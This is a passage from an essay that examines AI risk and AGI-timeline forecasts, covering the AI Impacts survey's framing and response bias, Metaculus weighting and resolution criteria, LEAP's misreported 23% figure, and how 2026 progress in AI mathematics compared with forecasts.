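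Grace doubts that AI researchers who say 5% mean something far smaller. She argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that someone whose real guess is 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would get to 5%. But the graduates in FRI's experiment did something very similar, giving a median of 5% in one format and less than a millionth in the other. They were probably picking a number that seemed small on the scale in front of them, rather than rounding.

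She also points out that many researchers gave 10%, 50% or more, and it would be strange if they all meant something minuscule. This is convincing about those people, but it is weaker support for the median. If everyone who answered below 10% on the second question in the table really meant one in a million, the median would be one in a million, but the share giving at least 10% would still be 47%. The 47% is therefore safer to quote than the median.

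Grace adds that she knows of only one study with this result, and that people who have thought more about AI's effects, and have presumably met other examples of rare events, don't give lower numbers. Both points are fair, and AI researchers are also more used to probabilities than the public. But the format still doubled their forecast of the time until machines can do every task.

### Who answered and who declined

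Many critics doubt that the respondents represent the field, because only 15% of those contacted took part. Grace replies that this rate is normal, since surveys with more than 20,000 invitations typically get about 10%. A normal response rate can still produce a biased sample, so her other evidence matters more.

The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Of the people who answered any questions, 95% reached the end, so few sceptics could have quit in annoyance at the extinction questions. The researchers also looked up 589 people who had not responded and compared them with 369 who had. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face told Scientific American she suspected that busy senior people would ignore the email, and people with at least 1,000 citations were indeed less likely to respond. But seniority hardly affected the answers. 58%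 of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 59% of those with at least 1,000 citations. People in Asia were also underrepresented, and respondents who had studied there gave higher risks, so correcting for this would raise the risk estimates.

These checks can't detect people who stayed away because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part, telling Scientific American that many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of those who didn't respond had such reasons, and says the effect would still be small.

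Her claim holds, but narrowly. Suppose all objectors would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. If 10% of the non-respondents were objectors, the true median would be the 45th percentile of the actual responses, which is still 5%. If about 16% were, the median would fall below 5%.

Dietterich also objected that some questions require people to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything. The first question in the table does, but the other three don't and got answers at least as high, so the assumption probably didn't inflate the result. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took part and regretted it, complained that the questions never specify how AI would cause extinction. That objection is harder to answer, because two people who both write 5% may be picturing different events.

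Another complaint is that a questionnaire which keeps mentioning extinction will make people worry about it. Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing most worried them, and 3% named existential risk. Grace puts their response rate at 4%. Intelligibberish's headline *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) is as misleading as the ones about 5%, since a person can think extinction is 5% likely and still worry most about something else. Among ESPAI respondents, 86% thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any of the 11 possible harms they were asked about.

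Critics also distrust the organisers. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders close to effective altruism. Grace replies that funding for this work is easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to please anyone, and that it spends much of the money on payments to respondents, to reduce bias. When AI Impacts tried different logos and affiliations on its 2022 invitations, response rates barely changed, although she admits this was not a careful experiment. Her reply is a good answer to the suspicion that someone rigged the results, but it doesn't address the choice of subject. An organisation with other interests might have asked more questions about unemployment than about extinction.

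### Answers from people who had barely thought about it

Grace's best evidence against bias comes from a question about how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") or "a little" (it had come up in conversation a few times), the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for everyone. People who had thought so little about the subject are unlikely to have volunteered out of fear, so worried volunteers can't explain the 5%.

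But if people who can't remember thinking about a question give the same answer as the whole field, that answer may not reflect much knowledge of the question. They do know how AI systems work, which could inform their answers. Dietterich doubts that most respondents did a careful risk analysis, and AI Impacts didn't require them to justify their numbers.

The history of the figure supports this doubt. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys and the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier. The mean fell from 14% to 9% between those two surveys. Respondents may simply write 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

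Those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment. Learning about the subject may make people more worried, or worried people may spend more time on it, and Grace and colleagues say they can't tell which. Their appendix also gives two results for the broader "extremely bad" question that can't both be true of the same group. In one table, 71% of the people who had thought more gave over 10%, while in another, the median for people who had thought more is 5%.

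Experts who have long studied the question also disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the AI researchers Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero.

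## What standing forecasts measure on Metaculus and in an expert panel

A survey like AI Impacts' records what people thought in a particular month. Metaculus keeps its questions open for years, and LEAP surveys the same panel every month, so both can track changes in opinion.

Anyone can sign up to Metaculus and make forecasts. According to Metaculus, its headline figure, the Community Prediction, is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The site takes each person's latest forecast, numbers these from 1 for the oldest to *n* for the newest, and gives forecast number *k* a weight proportional to *e* raised to the power √*k*. If 1,900 people have standing forecasts, the newest 60 or so carry half the total weight. On questions about dates, each person submits a probability curve over possible dates, and Metaculus combines the curves using the same weights.

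Giving recent forecasts more weight is a sensible way to keep an old question current, since a forecast last updated in 2021 doesn't reflect later events. But it also makes a figure credited to 1,900 forecasters depend heavily on a few dozen who updated their forecasts recently.

Alongside the Community Prediction, Metaculus used to publish a second combined forecast that also gave more weight to people with good track records. For questions that resolved in 2021, the second forecast had a Brier score of 0.107 and the Community Prediction had 0.108. The more complex weighting made almost no difference to accuracy, at least on questions that resolved soon enough to check. Metaculus retired the second forecast in November 2024.

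### AGI as a checklist

Metaculus wants questions about tangible facts, and cites "When will the United States collapse?" as a bad example. Asking when AI will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do whatever people can do, has the same problem. Metaculus therefore uses two lists of tests instead, one for "weakly general" AI and a harder one for "general" AI.

To count as weakly general AI on Metaculus, a system must solve the maths section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from pictures of the pages. It must also explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The other tests are a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person, and a set of common-sense language puzzles. A single system has to do everything and be able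 to explain its work, so a company can't pass by combining a maths program with a game-playing program.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market version of the question, repeats its list of criteria for general AI. The first is a two-hour Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio, and judges are told to try to expose the machine. The others are a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects (MMLU), a set of programming problems (APPS), and a robotics task of assembling a model car from instructions.

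The question resolves only when every item is met. If each of four items has an 80% chance of being met by 2030 and the items are independent, the chance of meeting all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The forecast is therefore for the date when the last item is met, and that item may have little to do with why people care about AGI. Somebody also has to run the tests, and AI companies have little commercial reason to test their best models on a 1980s video game.

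The Turing test is also an odd choice because passing it may not coincide with transforming the economy. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post by a group of forecasters, points out that judges might still be able to spot an AI long after it had transformed the economy. An AI could also pass the test and have little economic effect, perhaps because it cost too much to run.

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, but only its administrators can resolve a question. They can annul it if events don't fit the wording, and they use their "best judgement" when the wording contains a mistake. As in Porter's example of the tax code, an official still has to apply the rules.

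In the second half of 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. The middle half of the combined forecast for general AI ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

The median for weakly general AI was 2050 in early 2020. It later fell to October 2042 and then, within about a year, to January 2026. January 2026 passed without a resolution, and the median is now later than it was then. The date for general AI has moved both earlier and later. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed April 2030 in early 2025, and a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 showed September 2032. The date has since moved almost two years earlier. Because recent forecasts carry so much weight, a change like that could reflect new evidence or a different group of a few dozen forecasters.

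### Why a correct forecast of extinction earns nothing

Metaculus also asks whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI. The Community Prediction is 1%, from 168 forecasters. The question covers extinction from any cause, although its timing makes AI the most obvious possible cause.

Metaculus designs its scores to reward people for stating their true beliefs, but it awards them only when a question resolves. If humans are extinct, nobody is there to receive a score. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and reports *q*. With probability *p* the score is worth nothing to them, whatever they reported. With probability 1 − *p* humans survive, and the forecaster receives the score for having said *q* when the answer was no. Their expected reward is

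(1 − *p*) × (score for *q* when the answer is no)

The first factor doesn't depend on *q*, and the second is highest when *q* is as low as the site allows. So someone who thinks extinction is 50% likely and someone who thinks it is one in a million have the same incentive to answer as close to zero as possible.

This doesn't prove that the 168 forecasters skewed their answers. Many of them probably care more about giving an honest warning than about Metaculus points. But if the 1% reflects what they believe, it isn't because of the scoring system.

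### How LEAP's 23% became a probability

LEAP began in June 2025 with 339 experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, say they wanted "prominent experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult". They recruited highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and people who work on policy. This method relies more openly on reputation than choosing experts from a tournament's applicants does. Narayanan, who co-wrote the essay calling AI risk probabilities too unreliable for policy, also co-wrote the LEAP paper.

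In the first three surveys, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote explanations for their answers. FRI usually reports the median answer. It uses the mean when people divide 100% among several options, because the medians may not add up to 100%. For example, if three people each put 60% on a different one of three options and 20% on each of the others, the median for every option is 20%, and the medians add up to only 60%.

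One of the questions that used the mean described three scenarios for AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. The original report gave 23% as the average expert's probability for the rapid scenario, but FRI had instead asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would say in 2030 that "rapid" was the best match.

Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the problem, and the blogger titotal worked out why it matters. A footnote in the report made the problem worse by describing yet another question, the probability that panellists would choose "rapid". titotal takes this to mean the probability that "rapid" would be the panel's most common answer.

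titotal imagines an expert who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. If it happens, the expert is 90% sure the panel will say so. If it doesn't, the expert still sees a 20% chance that the panel will say "rapid". The probability that the panel says "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 ≈ 36%

So an expert who believes rapid progress is 23% likely should answer 36%. By the same calculation, an expert who answered 23% would believe it is only about 4% likely.

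The best answer to the question FRI actually asked also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose 90% of panellists will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% will if it isn't. Under the rule FRI used, which squares the error, the best answer is again 36%. Under a rule that penalises the size of the error without squaring it, the best answer would be 20%, because the expert thinks that outcome is likelier. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. The question ran to three and a half pages, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Nobody can tell how many of the answers behind the 23% were forecasts of AI progress and how many were forecasts of what the panel would choose.

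FRI argued in its defence that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a direct question could never be scored, but a question about the panel's vote could. This resembles reciprocal scoring, except that the panellists predict a vote their peers will hold after the event. Karger added that a panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully predict what everyone else will say. He also argued that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had other evidence behind it.

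The last point is fair, and titotal accepts it. There is also a good case for asking a question that can be scored, but the direct question can be asked as well. titotal suggests asking both, which would show what experts believe about AI and what they think of the panel.

FRI corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The old version was still circulating in December, when Wladawsky-Berger (2025) told blog readers that the average expert saw "only a 23% chance".

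Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario has household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030, while Metaculus forecasters expect a reliable household robot in mid-2032. A panellist who thinks progress will fall short of all three scenarios still has to choose "slow", and because even that option assumes so much progress, "moderate" may look like the cautious answer. FRI could test for this framing effect by giving randomly assigned groups different versions of the question, as AI Impacts does.

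### What the panel forecast in 2026

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

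Both dates assume that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. For the experts, multiplying the two medians gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so 2050 is not the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%. That happens in roughly 2057, since the conditional forecast is 50% at 2050 and 75% at 2065.

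Metaculus' 2030 and LEAP's 2050 are 20 years apart partly because different people made the forecasts and partly because they were forecasting different events. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, so a robot that builds a model car would not count towards it. An AI that can pass a Turing test but can't do a lawyer's job as well as a very good lawyer would not meet it either. LEAP also requires a majority of panellists to be convinced.

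In the next survey, in May and June, FRI asked about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. It asked for separate forecasts for worlds with slow and rapid progress up to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports these expert medians:

| Catastrophe caused by AI | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
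|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Splitting the question this way is better than asking for one number, because it separates how dangerous people think advanced AI would be from how soon they expect it. But calculating an overall probability also requires knowing how likely each scenario is, and LEAP's misreported question did not measure that.

In the XPT, the medians for a catastrophe of this size by 2100 were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for experts. The 2026 summary gives medians for experts only, so it doesn't let us tell whether that gap has narrowed. On other questions the two groups are now close, and superforecasters sometimes see more risk. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert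 and 35% for the public.

The best evidence of convergence comes from 264 experts and superforecasters who twice rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, nine months apart. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the difference from 0.36 to 0.17. Because the same people answered both times, a change in membership can't explain the narrowing.

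LEAP has no similar connection to the XPT. FRI chose LEAP's experts for their prominence, while many of the XPT's experts had ties to effective altruism. XPT participants also debated for months and gave one overall forecast instead of two conditional ones. LEAP's experts might look closer to superforecasters simply because they were less worried to begin with.

### Mathematics arrived early

In 2025, LEAP asked experts for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. Only one of these seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize, had been solved. The median expert gave a 60% chance of this by 2040. A quarter of experts gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%.

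On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof, produced by an internal AI system, that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. The paper, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers the day after the announcement.

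A 60% forecast of an event that happens earns a Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast (lower scores are better). But according to Bazir, in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, the experts also gave only a 20% chance by 2030, and that forecast scores 0.64. The panel looks respectable at one deadline and poor at the other. The 2030 forecast is more informative because the surprise was how soon the event happened.

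Resolution criteria matter even for something as definite as a proof. LEAP's wording covers both results because it counts substantial help. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so Alpöge's collaboration with Claude may never count. The median forecast in mid-2026 was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. According to MathWorld, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, waits at least two years after publication before it considers a solution.

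Other forecasts about AI missed in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, LEAP's median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they reached $100 billion by July.

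AI researchers' forecasts for mathematics were even later. Todd reports that in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd, who had joined LEAP and was more bullish than most, gave only a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

Todd's review is one person's selection of forecasts, and many of them depend on the same trend. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Still, the errors mostly point one way, as they would if forecasters shared a bias.

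The superforecasters seem to have adjusted their forecasts. In spring 2026 they expected that by 2028 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The experts expected this by 2030. Both groups expected the longest such task to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

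These misses are a reason to give more weight to the rapid-progress column of LEAP's catastrophe table, because faster progress makes that scenario more likely. An expert who gives catastrophe a 2% chance in a slower scenario and 10% in the rapid one should then raise their overall estimate, even if they haven't changed their mind about how dangerous AI is in either. The misses don't show that the panel underestimates the danger of AI, since short-run accuracy in the XPT had almost no relation to forecasts of long-term risk.
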